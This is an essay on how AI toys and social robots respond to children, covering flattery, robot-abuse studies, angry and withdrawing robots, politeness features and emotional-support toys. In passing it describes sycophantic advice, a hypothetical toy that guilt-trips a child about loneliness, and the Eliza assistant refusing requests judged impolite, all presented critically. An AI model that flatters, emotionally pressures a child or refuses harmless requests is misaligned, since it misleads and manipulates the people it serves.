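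Giving a reason helps most when the child can check it without trusting the toy. For example, the toy could say, "I think spiders have eight legs. Can you find a picture and count them?" The doll and robots in the three experiments gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether reasons would have made the children think for themselves or just made the machines more persuasive.

Admitting uncertainty is honest for a device that often mishears, and it may also make a child less likely to defer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective, so a toy that sounds objective may have too much influence. But the toy should not give in merely because the child repeats herself. If she says "No, six!" it can answer, "I still think it's eight, but I could be wrong. Where did you see six?" If she turns out to have counted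 the legs on an ant, the toy can agree that ants have six, which sets a good example of changing an answer because of new information.

The toy can also use a question to object without accusing the child. When she changes her secret animal to a teapot in the guessing game, the toy might say, "You told me it was an animal. Are we changing the rules?" If she says yes, they are playing a new game, and she is entitled to decide this because no other child is losing. If her brother is playing too, he should have a say. Oh and colleagues similarly conclude from their interviews that the child should lead pretend play and that the AI should offer only brief prompts.

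A plush toy without a camera can't judge a child's drawing, so "Wow, it's beautiful!" falsely implies that it has seen the picture. "I can't see it. What's the best bit?" is true and shows interest. If the child insists on hearing that her drawing is the best in the world, the toy can say that it doesn't know all the drawings in the world and ask who she wants to show it to. A toy with a camera can mention something specific in the picture without ranking it.

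The toy should respond more firmly to the plan to leave Maya alone at lunch, because going along with it would hurt another child. The toy could say, "I won't help with that. Maya would have nobody to sit with. Did something happen?" It should then suggest talking to Maya or a teacher, without deciding who started the quarrel, since it has heard only one side. Families disagree about other moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, and there the toy can explain that people have different views and send the child to her parents. It should not treat unkindness the same way, because most families agree that it is wrong to gang up on a classmate. A toy that answers "Ask a grown-up" every time is avoiding disagreement, just as a toy that flatters the child is.

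### Helping children settle their own quarrels

A robot can also help children handle disagreements with each other. In *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening* (2018), Solace Shen, Petr Slovak and Malte Jung had 32 pairs of children aged 3 to 6 play together for 50 minutes. Keepon, a small robot controlled by a hidden person, led them through five activities. With some pairs, it also pointed out when a conflict was starting and prompted the children to find a solution. These pairs were more likely to settle their conflicts constructively than pairs for whom the robot only led the activities. The robot didn't have to be able to tell who was right, and each child was dealing with another child who really minded losing a toy.

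Children may listen to a robot more readily than to an adult. Michael Tscholl, a researcher on another project, wrote on the website STEM for All (2019) that children usually complied quickly when a robot asked them to take turns, but were much less compliant when a person asked. He gave no figures, and the robot's novelty could explain the difference. If he is right, a robot could help settle a quarrel over blocks, but children might also accept an unfair decision from it.

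Children can also mediate disputes themselves. Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues ran a small study, *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*, in which elementary school pupils practised mediating a dispute between robots. An AI toy could offer something similar by playing two dragons who both want the same cave and asking the child what they should do. A toy that steps into real quarrels would be much harder to build, because its software would have to tell a fight from a noisy game of pirates, which Keepon's hidden operator could do by watching.

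## Responding to insults and rough handling

Takayuki Kanda notes in *Moral interaction for social robots* (2023) that most people treat social robots well but some bully them. He has helped to run much of the research on children who bully robots. That research mostly concerns robots that move about in public places and need to get past children. A toy doesn't need to get past anyone, so a response that works in a shopping mall may be wrong for a bedroom.

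### Why children attacked a robot in a mall

Dražen Brščić, Kanda and colleagues had a humanoid robot, Robovie 2, patrol a shopping complex in Osaka under remote control. When somebody blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside. Most adults did, according to Futurism's *How an Abused Robot was Trained to Run from Children*, but children linked hands in a ring around it or covered its eyes. Some then kicked and punched it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that one child called it an idiot eight times, and that a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

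Researchers call insults and rough handling directed at robots "robot abuse". Brščić and colleagues define it as behaviour that is persistently offensive or physically violent and that violates the robot's role or its humanlike or animal-like nature. A child who teases a robot once and wanders off is engaging in adversarial play, not abuse.

Over 13 days in the same mall, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9 whom they had seen seriously abusing the robot. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% of them described it as human-like and only 13% as machine-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. The children said they did it mainly because they were curious about how the robot would react, because they enjoyed it, or because other children were doing it.

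Many of these children already believed the robot could suffer and attacked it anyway. But the researchers interviewed only children who had attacked it, so the interviews cannot show how many others, if any, left it alone because they thought it could suffer. The safest conclusion is that believing the robot could suffer does not reliably stop a child who is curious or having fun.

Children may also mistreat a toy because they are angry that it disappointed them, a motive that was mostly absent with the mall robot. In one of the comics that Dangol and colleagues collected, a boy drew himself angrily confronting an AI toy and then putting it in the trash.

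### How one child's teasing becomes a group attack

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) followed nine children from their first encounter with a robot, through serious abuse, until they left. From these cases they built a four-stage model: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They then checked it against 12 hours of observations covering 522 children, and 40 hours covering 363 children who had physically abused the robot.

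At every stage, a child's behaviour towards the robot was linked to what other children were doing. Children were more likely to approach the robot if others were already there, to begin mild abuse if another child was doing it, and to hit the robot if another child had. Physical abuse tended to become severe when a second child joined in or when others encouraged the first. These are correlations, and children who enjoy rough play may simply spend time together, but the pattern fits what children said in interviews about copying each other.

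Once several children have joined in abusing a robot, it can do very little to stop them. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) therefore concentrates on the first child's first attempts. A toy at home will often be alone with one child, who has nobody to copy or impress. The mall setting is more like siblings sharing a toy, or a birthday party.

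### Asking, pleading and running away

In the mall, polite requests did not get children to stop, and Nishiwaki and colleagues reported that strong or emotional words did not work well either. Naver Labs, a South Korean robotics company, had a similar experience with AROUND, a service robot that made warning sounds when it detected abuse. Jason Choi, who worked there, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* that such reactions tend to excite children's curiosity and keep the abuse going.

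The mall results give no reason to expect a short spoken rule, such as "No name-calling in our games", to stop a determined child, especially one with an audience. The rule is otherwise the most defensible reply to an insult. A designer who includes it should treat it as information for the child and decide separately what the toy does when the child ignores it.

The evidence on sadness is contradictory and mostly anecdotal. In the early 2000s, Mark Scheeff and colleagues took a remotely operated robot called Sparky into public places, where boys were sometimes aggressive towards it. Angry expressions seemed to help, while other emotional expressions tended to make matters worse. Crying, however, seemed to work for RUBI, a robot for children aged 18 to 24 months. In NBC News' *Future of education?*, Javier Movellan recalls that the children destroyed RUBI's arm within two hours, and that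 after his team made it cry when it was in danger, "the kids stopped". Neither team ran a controlled comparison. A toddler may take crying for real distress, or may just find the noise unpleasant.

The radio programme Radiolab ran an experiment with a toy closer to a plush one. It asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a furry electronic toy, upside down. They held the Barbie for a long time and quickly let go of the hamster. The Furby protested loudly, and the children said they worried about hurting it even though they knew it was a toy. But they were following an adult's instructions, not trying to find out what would annoy it.

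The evidence is better for robots that escape abuse. Brščić and colleagues modelled the children's behaviour in the mall and found that abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adult nearby. They then programmed the robot to estimate the risk from how long a person had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was and whether the people around it were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a taller person or a busier spot. This reduced abuse in the real mall, although the robot had to abandon its patrol each time. The method worked by moving the robot close to adults, and it may not have made the children any less keen to hit the robot.

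### Stopping the fun

The best evidence for withdrawal comes from Shelly, a robot tortoise from Naver Labs and two South Korean universities. Shelly is large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. Its shell has lights and touch sensors, and its head and limbs wiggle. If a child hit, kicked or lifted it, Shelly pulled in its head and limbs, switched off its lights and did nothing for 14 seconds. Children abused Shelly significantly less when it hid like this than when it did not hide. *Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) also reports that hiding for an appropriate time kept the children interested in the robot.

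Hiding could encourage or discourage hitting, depending on how long the tortoise stayed hidden. When the researchers cut the pause to 7 seconds, abuse increased because children treated the hiding as a reward. When they extended it to 28 seconds, the children got bored and left.

The researchers had told the children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it. They expected the pause to work because a hiding tortoise is no fun, not because children would feel sorry for it. If they were right, a toy could pause without the story about fear and still discourage abuse. They did not test this, and they did not check whether children became gentler with other robots.

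Some of the effect came from other children. When one child hit Shelly and the game stopped, others who wanted to keep playing complained to that child, and children who had met Shelly before told newcomers to pet it instead of hitting it. In the mall, by contrast, attacks on the robot entertained everyone watching. Stopping the game also takes it away from children who have done nothing wrong, which at home could easily start a quarrel between siblings.

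A more troubling form of withdrawal is love withdrawal, which Barber classed as psychological control when parents use it. Nishiwaki and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Jorge Gallego Pérez and others that suggested a robot might reduce abuse this way. Even if love withdrawal protects the robot, it can still be a bad way to treat a child.

### Appealing to bystanders

Bystanders might also help a robot that is being abused. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found peers step in during about 20 to 25% of bullying episodes among schoolchildren, and that in elementary schools their intervention stops more than half of the bullying. Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether people would also step in for Cozmo, a small toy robot that makes sounds but does not speak.

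Their 48 participants were all adults. Each took turns at a Braille memory task with a man who was secretly working for the researchers. Whenever he made a mistake, he took it out on Cozmo, first with insults and later by shaking it and knocking it over. With some participants, Cozmo ignored him. With others, it played a sad animation and shut down for 15 seconds, or played sad and then angry animations.

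Participants who saw the robot shut down rated the verbal mistreatment as more serious (6.63 on a seven-point scale) than those who saw it react emotionally (5.13) or not react (5.06). They also felt more distressed than those who saw the emotional reaction. But the robot's response did not significantly affect whether participants intervened. More than half said something to discourage the man, but nobody told him outright to stop, and 45 of the 48 set the robot upright. Five people found the robot annoying, all in the groups where it reacted emotionally. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may have looked able to defend itself.

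A later experiment at Yale, which IEEE Spectrum describes in *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, added two more Cozmos as witnesses. Adults were more likely to step in when these robots looked sad about the abuse than when the robots did nothing, though the adults' survey answers did not show more empathy for the abused robot. The man abusing the robot also pointed out that the other robots looked sad, so participants did not have to notice it themselves.

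Neither experiment tested children. Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both, expects that children would help too, especially if they knew what a bystander can do. The mall observations suggest they are at least as likely to join in the abuse. Sympathy may also depend on a robot's appearance. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating robots that ranged from spider-like to humanoid, and found that how human a robot seemed determined whether people gave it moral consideration.

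### Three ways for a robot to get angry

Scheeff's anecdote about anger helped inspire an experiment by Nishiwaki and colleagues, the most careful test of an emotional display against children's misbehaviour. To design the displays, they showed videos of children abusing a robot to ten members of their laboratory and asked how they would behave if they were the robot and felt angry. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers turned into displays of furious, quiet and scolding anger. In an online survey, 112 adults recognized all three as anger.

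The experiment involved 23 children aged 7 to 9 in Japan, 12 boys and 11 girls. Each did arithmetic for six minutes and then had a six-minute break in a room that Robovie-II was patrolling. A student stood in the robot's way to show what would happen and invited the child to try. Once the child had seen the robot react, the student went to sit in a corner, and the researchers counted how often the child blocked the robot after that. Every child did this four times, once with each kind of anger and once with a robot that only made calm requests. A new hat and name tag made it look like a different robot each time.

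| Robot's reaction | Movement | Voice and words | Children who called it scary | Times a child blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm gestures | Unchanged voice; "Please, move aside" | 0 of 23 | 4.65 on average |
| Furious anger | Turns from side to side and swings an arm | Louder, faster and higher; "Get out of the way, now!" | 9 | 2.91 on average |
| Quiet anger | Looks down and swings a clenched fist | Louder and lower; "I am really getting angry" | 5 | No significant difference from calm |
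| Scolding anger | Points and lectures | Slightly louder; long sentences about bullying | 7 | No significant difference from calm |

The robot's furious anger reduced the number of obstructions by 37% (p = 0.011), but no kind of anger significantly changed the total time that children spent in its way. Some children kept blocking the robot for long periods whatever it did, while four spent less than ten seconds in its way across all four sessions, so an average is a poor guide to how a particular child will react.

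The children easily recognized the anger. Fifteen said that at least some of the robots looked troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them. Thirteen expressed curiosity or amusement. One child said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity." The researchers suspect that fury worked because it was scary, but they did not measure fear directly. Children were nearly as likely to describe scolding as scary, which makes this explanation less certain.

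The researchers had expected scolding to work better than the other two kinds of anger. They made the scolding robot's sentences slightly too hard for children so that it would seem intelligent, because an earlier study had found young adults less willing to destroy an intelligent robot. Children did rate the scolding robot as more intelligent than the furious or quiet one; two called it smart, and one compared it to a typical mother. But scolding did not significantly deter them.

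The student had invited the children to block the robot, so they may have been copying him or playing along, and some would probably never have started on their own. The researchers reply that children in the mall also copied others, and that most ignored the student once he sat down. The result comes from a single robot, tested in one laboratory with each child separately.

### When the robot loses its temper

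A robot that switched from calm to furious in an instant would seem unnatural, and Nishiwaki and colleagues wanted to keep full anger for the most serious cases. They gave the robot an anger level between 0 and 100, which changes over a period of *t* seconds as follows:

- While a child blocks the robot: new level = min(100, old level + 2*t*)
- Otherwise: new level = max(0, old level − 0.5*t*)

The "min" and "max" keep the level between 0 and 100. Below 65, the robot makes calm requests. From 65 it shows mild anger, and from 95 it shows strong anger. When mildly angry, the robot changes its voice half as much as when strongly angry and uses gentler words and gestures.

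If a child steps in front of a calm robot and stays there, the robot's anger level rises from zero by 2 points a second. The robot becomes mildly angry at 65 points, after 32.5 seconds, and strongly angry at 95 points, after 47.5 seconds. It reaches the maximum of 100 after 50 seconds. If the child then moves away, the level falls by only half a point a second. The robot is no longer strongly angry after about 10 seconds, but it takes 70 seconds to become calm and 200 to return to zero. The difference in speed imitates human anger, which usually rises quickly and fades slowly.

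Because the level falls so slowly, recent behaviour still affects how the robot reacts. Suppose a child drives the level to 100 and then leaves the robot alone for 80 seconds. The level drops to 60 and the robot sounds calm again, but only 2.5 seconds of blocking will make it angry. A child who doesn't know about the hidden level may find this unfair.

Under this rule, the robot can also show anger at a child who blocks it repeatedly for short periods. If a child blocks the robot for 10 seconds and then steps aside for 20, each round adds 20 points and then removes 10. The robot first shows anger in the sixth round, when the level peaks at 70. In general, the level rises from round to round if the child is in the way for more than a fifth of the time.

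The researchers chose these numbers by hand and made the robot quick to anger so that the experiment would not take too long. They say the change should be slower in real use, so that the robot gets angry only at children who persistently ignore its polite requests.

The children also found a gap in the rule. The robot counted only a person standing in front of it as an obstruction. Many children followed closely behind it or walked beside it instead, and it did not react. One of them remarked that a person would have minded. An insult detector in a toy would have similar gaps, and children would have much more time to find them.

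### Whether a robot should show anger at all

Nishiwaki and colleagues are cautious about using their result to justify building angry robots. They argue in favour of anger that abusing robots might make people less sensitive to bad behaviour towards other people. They suggest that in a school with a bullying problem, a limited display of anger that stops the abuse might be acceptable if parents and teachers agreed to it. They would still try other methods first and avoid frightening children unnecessarily.

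They also set out the case for a complete ban, which holds that a robot should never scare or hurt people, even if nothing else stops the abuse, and that adults should instead teach children not to mistreat robots, as they do with animals. The researchers ask why so many people find this appealing. People expect a dog to get angry if someone keeps poking it, and designers already give robots many other artificial emotions, so it is not obvious why anger should be the exception.

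One answer is that a dog's anger protects it from being hurt, whereas a robot's anger protects its task or its owner's property, and somebody chose to protect these by frightening a child. The researchers themselves ask who would be responsible if a robot's anger frightened a child too much, and they conclude that the question needs careful debate.

The case for anger is much weaker for a toy. A heavy robot can injure someone if children push it over, and it cannot do its job if they block it, but neither problem arises when a child calls a plush rabbit stupid. The mall researchers could also count any drop in abuse as a success, even if the children were merely scared off, whereas scaring a child away defeats the purpose of a toy.

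### From the patrol route to the bedroom

If a small plush rabbit shouted in anger, a nine-year-old might find it hilarious and insult it again to hear more, while a four-year-old alone in the dark might be terrified. The experiment doesn't show how the younger child would react, because its participants were at least seven and had an adult in the room. Speech recognition errors make the risk worse, since the toy would sometimes shout at a child who had said nothing rude.

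Pleading is no safer, because a child may want a reaction. The designer Michal Luria has proposed machines that people attack to relieve anger, including a cushion that shakes harder the more sharp tools someone sticks into it. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* reports her claim that an object that reacts as if in pain gives more relief than one that does nothing, but expresses doubt that such objects are good for people. If she is right about the relief, a child would find it more satisfying to throw a toy that yelps than a silent one.

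Rough handling is also hard to detect. In the experiment with adults, Cozmo reacted to sudden acceleration, to someone forcing its head or lift out of position, and to curse words it recognized. A plush toy with a motion sensor would register a throw, but also a fall from the bed or an enthusiastic dance. Children start a conversation with Curio's toys by shaking them, so a shake cannot count as abuse on those toys.

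A toy can give a child a true, practical reason to stop without claiming any feelings. When Tan and colleagues asked their adult participants why they had helped Cozmo, 18 answers were about feeling bad for it, but 14 were about wanting it to work and 9 were about not wanting it to break. A toy could say, for example, "Throwing can break my speaker. Want to throw a pillow instead?" The toy offers a pillow because the child may only have wanted something to throw.

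If the child carries on, a short pause is the most promising next step, because it makes the toy boring but not frightening. A 14-second pause worked for Shelly, a moving robot tortoise, with groups of children, but a toymaker would have to find the right length for one child playing with a talking rabbit. The toy should announce the pause in a flat voice and then resume on its own, without sounding hurt or waiting for an apology.

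A designer could adapt the anger level to decide when the toy pauses, without having the toy display anger. Suppose, for illustration, that each insult the toy detects adds 30 points, the level falls by half a point a second, and the toy pauses at 65. One or two misheard sentences would never trigger a pause on their own. Three detected insults would trigger one only if they came within 50 seconds, because the level would then rise by 90 points and fall by no more than 25. A child could learn to trigger the pause on purpose, but this method makes the toy less likely to punish a child for something the toy misheard.

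It may work better for a robot to respond to gentle handling than to rough handling. Scientific American describes a study in which toddlers spent several sessions with QRIO, a small humanoid robot, and an inert toy robot called Robby. They often manhandled Robby but came to touch QRIO much as they touched each other, mostly on the arms and hands. When QRIO giggled, they petted its face and head. Children also seem to think of gentle handling themselves. In the workshops behind *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025), educators mainly wanted an animal-like robot to teach children what not to do, while the children concentrated on feeding it, stroking it and sitting with it on the sofa. A toy that hums when stroked gives a curious child a response to discover without treating it roughly.

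A plush toy can't run to an adult as Robovie did, but at home a parent is often in the next room and willing to act. In *Parental Responses to Aggressive Child Behavior towards Robots, Smart Speakers, and Tablets*, Naggita, Athiley and colleagues asked 332 American parents to imagine that their child had behaved like a woman in a video. Parents who saw her curse at or shake a device were more concerned than those who saw her calmly give up on a game (4.15 versus 3.02 on a five-point scale), and more inclined to take the device away. The type of device (robot, speaker or tablet) made little difference. The concerned parents most often mentioned their child's lack of patience or emotional control. Those are reasons to talk to the child, and a parent who hears the toy announce a pause has a chance to do so.

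## Teaching courtesy and care, and whether the lesson reaches people

Parents who worry when a child curses at a robot are mostly worried about the child. Makers would have a strong reason to build in objections if insulting a talking plush rabbit made children crueller to classmates, or if a rabbit that objected made them kinder. When children carry a habit learned with a machine into how they treat people or animals, this is called transfer. It could make them kinder or crueller, or it might hardly happen at all, because children already talk differently to a baby, a dog and a head teacher.

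Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI toy's answer to an insult changes how a child treats people. The closest experiments are about smaller habits, mostly saying "please".

### Rewarding the word "please"

As smart speakers spread, parents and journalists worried that children who barked orders at them would become bossy. In April 2018, Amazon announced Magic Word, a feature of its children's service for Alexa that offers "positive reinforcement" when a child says "please" while asking a question (Amazon, 2018). Alexa would reply "thanks for asking so nicely", according to the public broadcaster KQED. Google followed in November with Pretty Please. In *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays*, Rincon (2018) recommended it for adults as well as children. Someone who politely asked for a timer might hear, "Thanks for asking so nicely. Alright, 5 minutes. Starting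 now."

Both features reward politeness and ignore its absence. *Excuse Me, Robot* (2020) reports that Amazon first developed a stricter mode in which requests failed without "please", but switched to praise after hearing that the strict mode would probably backfire. Praise also does less harm when the device misses a child's "please", because the child loses only a compliment, whereas the strict mode would have refused a polite request.

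Neither company's announcement included any evidence that children became more polite to anyone. A child could easily learn that saying "please" gets a compliment from a smart speaker and still have no reason to say it to a brother.

Adults seldom set an example of courtesy toward AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 conversations with AI by the user's tone and rated 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse, unsoftened commands. Only 5.6% were polite, and 0.9% were rude. If bluntness toward machines spread easily to how people treat each other, it would probably show in adults who use assistants a lot. BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) describes a study that surveyed and observed 274 adults and found little reason to think it does. That finding may not apply to young children, whose manners are still forming.

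### An assistant that refuses rude requests

In *If You Ask Nicely* (Bonfert, Lange and colleagues, 2018), 20 adults used a fictional voice assistant called Eliza, which rejected requests it classified as impolite. Most participants accepted this, and they said "please" significantly more often. Afterwards, though, many said Eliza was not entitled to politeness, and criticized its attitude or its refusal to help.

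The experiment shows that a machine can get adults to say a word by withholding a service. It didn't test how they spoke to people later, and their complaints suggest that they learned what Eliza required without agreeing with it. A child who must say "please" before a toy will tell a story may also learn the rule without agreeing with it. Refusing would also be out of proportion, since forgetting "please" harms nobody. A toy designed to encourage the word can answer the request either way and thank the child for saying "please".

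### Whether a required "please" carries over

A later experiment, *Fresh Start* (Wen, Hanson and colleagues, 2023), did measure how people spoke to one another. In it, 69 adults, mostly engineering students, each ran a pretend food-delivery service with a humanoid robot called Pepper and two human teammates. For each of ten orders, the participant told Pepper what the kitchen should cook, then asked a human teammate to deliver it. Pepper responded only to sentences that began with a set phrase, which the researchers varied.

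They measured politeness by the use of "please" and of indirect requests, such as "Could you take this to Main Street?", which English speakers generally find more polite than commands.

| Phrase required for the robot | Indirect requests to the robot | "Please" in requests to people |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Excuse me, Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Pepper, please" | 27% | 46% |

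Saying "please" seems to have carried over from the robot to people. The evidence is moderate. The data would be about seven times as likely if "Pepper, please" and "Hey Pepper" had different effects as they would be if the effects were the same, but the comparison of all three groups was inconclusive. The more considerate, indirect phrasing did not carry over. In every group, 74% to 86% of requests to people were indirect, whatever participants had been saying to the robot.

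Requiring "please" also made people less polite to Pepper by the second measure, because a sentence that starts with "Pepper, please" is most naturally finished as an order ("tell the kitchen to make a cheeseburger"). So a toy that checks only for "please" could reward a child for giving commands.

The task took five to seven minutes, and participants alternated between the robot and a human, so they may just have been repeating a word they had said a few seconds earlier. A lasting habit would have to persist the next day and with other people.

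### What children did with "bungo"

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, studied this question with 22 children aged 5 to 10. Each child used a tablet to chat with an animated character that a hidden researcher controlled. The character explained that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. It then occasionally slowed to about a fifth of normal speed. Fourteen children used the word correctly the first time, and the rest learned it after one to three reminders.

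The researchers had invented the word so that no child could have learned it elsewhere. Other speakers then slowed down in the same way but didn't mention the word.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, alone with the child in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent at home, usually within a day | 11 of 20 (55%) |
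| A researcher the child did not know | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children said the word flatly to the characters, as if pressing a button, but 11 of the 13 who tried it on a parent in the laboratory did so playfully or affectionately. One girl grinned and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it. Several parents independently described it as an inside joke. Two children were annoyed instead and asked their parents to stop.

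With the researcher, most children waited politely while she slowly finished the question, though some smirked or glanced at their parent. They had plainly noticed something, so the most likely explanation is that they thought the word was unsuitable for a stranger. But the researcher always came last in the laboratory, and she was an adult conducting an interview, either of which could also explain why they waited.

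When it announced the study, the University of Washington suggested that parents might not need to worry about voice assistants making children bossier. The result supports this for strangers but is less reassuring about families, because more than half the children used the habit they learned from the machine with their parents. A child who enjoys calling a toy "dumb-dumb" might well try it on a parent or a sister as a joke, but not on a teacher. Hiniker and colleagues did not test how children spoke to siblings or friends, who would probably hear most of this language.

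"Bungo" is also a poor stand-in for an insult. The word was new, useful and harmless, whereas a seven-year-old has had years to learn what happens when you call someone stupid. Insults should therefore carry over to people less readily than "bungo" did. But the study lasted only one session, and a child who insults a toy every day for a year might be more likely to carry the habit over.

Hiniker and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that a device could teach children phrases worth repeating and leave parents to build on them. Their examples include asking clarifying questions and saying "What I'm hearing you say is...". An AI toy could do this without objecting to anything. If it says "Let me check I understood you" whenever it is unsure, the child will hear the phrase often and may start using it with their family.

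### Purrble, a toy that needs calming

Some products and prototypes teach by showing distress. Unlike a toy that protests at an insult, they show distress that has a clear cause, and the child can relieve it, which ends the episode.

Purrble is a small plush animal introduced to families as an anxious creature. It vibrates to imitate a heartbeat, which is fast when the toy wakes. Shaking it, moving it suddenly or pressing its ears startles it again. Stroking and hugging it gradually slow the heartbeat until it becomes a purr, according to *Investigating the Feasibility, Acceptability, and Appropriation of a Socially Assistive Robot*. The toy sighs, coos and giggles but doesn't speak, and it has no screen, AI or internet connection.

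Its designers worked on it for two years with children aged 6 to 10. According to *They Don't Come With a Handbook*, they expected children to calm themselves by soothing the toy, and eventually to reach for it when upset. Petr Slovák, who led the work, told King's College London that the toy draws children's attention away from their own problems and puts them in the role of caregiver.

*A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* reports the best trial so far, which involved an older group of 153 people aged 16 to 25 who had thoughts of self-harm. All made a safety plan, and a random half also received a Purrble, a robot toy. Over 13 weeks, those with the toy came to report less difficulty managing their emotions, by an average of 3.04 points on a questionnaire (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 4.92). King's College London reports that they also had 4.62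 times the odds of a meaningful improvement in depressive symptoms. The trial found no significant effect on self-harm. The benefit was limited among transgender participants, who made up about half the sample, and the team is now investigating why, according to MindTech.

The comparison group had no toy, so the trial can't show that the anxious heartbeat mattered. A plush animal that purred from the start might have worked as well. The trial also didn't measure whether anyone became kinder to other people, which isn't Purrble's purpose.

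There is less evidence from children. Theofanopoulou, Isbister and colleagues (2019), in *Technology-enabled prevention intervention to promote emotion regulation in middle childhood*, gave an early version to 11 children aged 6 to 10 for a week, without instructions, to see whether the idea was workable. *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence* set out the design of a randomized trial with 134 children aged 8 to 10 whose parents had reported emotional or behavioural difficulties. No results from the trial seem to have been published.

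### Robots that stand in for animals

A robot dog that yelps when a child pulls its tail shows the child that this would hurt a real dog, even though the robot, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. A talking rabbit's complaint about being called stupid can't be justified in the same way, because insults don't bother real rabbits.

*Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* reports a study with 11 Scottish animal-welfare educators, who had seen children handle toys and robots roughly. They feared that if a robot didn't react to rough handling, children would treat pets the same way. Nine of them designed robots with negative reactions, such as pulling a paw away, retreating, growling or hissing. They wanted these reactions even if they were frightening, since a robot that growls won't go on to bite, as a dog might. They also insisted that children be able to see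 the reaction clearly and connect it with what they had just done.

Because rough handling is hard to detect, such a robot might growl at the wrong moments, which would teach children that animals are unpredictable.

The 24 children in the workshops mostly imagined looking after the robot, and only one gave it fearful reactions to things like shouting. Some thought a robot could help a child who had been bitten feel less scared, though a growling robot might be a bad start for that child. Nobody in either group designed a robot that talked. The workshops produced ideas rather than a finished robot, so nobody has tested whether children would treat the cat at home more gently afterwards.

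### Practising how to stop a bully

REMind is a role-play game in which the robots' distress is caused by other robots. Sanoubari et al. (2026) argue in *Aesthetics of Robot-Mediated Applied Drama* that conventional anti-bullying lessons give children knowledge but little practice in using it. In the game, a child watches three tabletop robots with animated faces. A robot named Fuse mocks and excludes another named Jitter, while the third, the child's avatar, watches without intervening.

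The child talks about what each robot might be thinking, then chooses whether the avatar should comfort Jitter or be firm with Fuse. The child acts out the part on camera, and the avatar replays the scene with the child's voice and facial expressions. Fuse backs down in one version and retaliates in another, but Jitter feels better either way.

In *Play-Testing REMind*, Sanoubari, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried the two-hour game with 18 children aged 9 and 10. On average, the children rated their ability to defend a victim at 39.2 out of 100 before the game and 53.9 after it. All but one said they felt sad for Jitter. Their empathy scores rose by 15.7 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The two empathy scores are also hard to compare because the questions asked about a bullied person before the game and a bullied robot after it.

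Up to a month later, 12 of the children met to discuss the game. At least four said they had since stood up to a real bully, and two of them had used the words they made up for the robot. This is the most direct hint in any of these studies that what children practise with a robot carries over to other children. But the children were speaking in front of the people who had made the game, and there was no control group, so some of them might have stood up to the bully anyway.

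The game also depended on a drama facilitator in the room and a hidden operator, and Sanoubari and colleagues think the facilitator should stay human. A plush toy in a child's bedroom would have neither, but it could still use the basic plot by telling a story in which one dragon is cruel to another and asking the child what a third dragon should say. The child would then practise helping, whereas a toy that protests at an insult puts the child in the role of the culprit.

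An earlier paper on the game, *What Makes an Educational Robot Game Fun?* (2024), distinguishes bullying from teasing by an imbalance of power, an intention to harm, and repetition. A child who calls a toy dumb once is not bullying it by this definition, so the toy shouldn't call it bullying.

### Distress that only company can relieve

If a toy says "I get so lonely when you go to school," the child has caused this distress only by going about normal life and can relieve it only by staying home. The child will hear the same complaint the next day, and learns no skill from it except how to keep the toy company. The Tamagotchi that worried Noel Sharkey's daughter worked in much the same way, because feeding it only postponed the next demand.

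"You hurt my feelings" falls somewhere in between. If the toy heard correctly, the complaint has a cause, but the child may not know how to resolve it. If saying "sorry" is enough, the child learns that the word ends the complaint.

Purrble partly shares this problem. It wakes up agitated even when nobody has mistreated it, and *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support* lists sustained engagement through caring for the device as part of how it should work. In a study of anxious university students, *Feasibility, Perceived Impact, and Acceptability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, about a third had stopped taking part by week 4, but the others used it steadily for seven weeks. That steady use is less encouraging if they were only looking after the toy than if it was helping them. Purrble does have the advantage that it needs no attention once it is calm,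 and the child can put it down.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether a toy's objections to insults change how children treat people, researchers could randomly assign children to four groups. Three groups would get AI toys that differ only in how they answer insults. One version would deflect cheerfully, as existing toys do, another would state a rule against name-calling, and the third would point out that the words would hurt a friend. The fourth group would get the same plush animal without electronics, to show whether talking toys have any effect.

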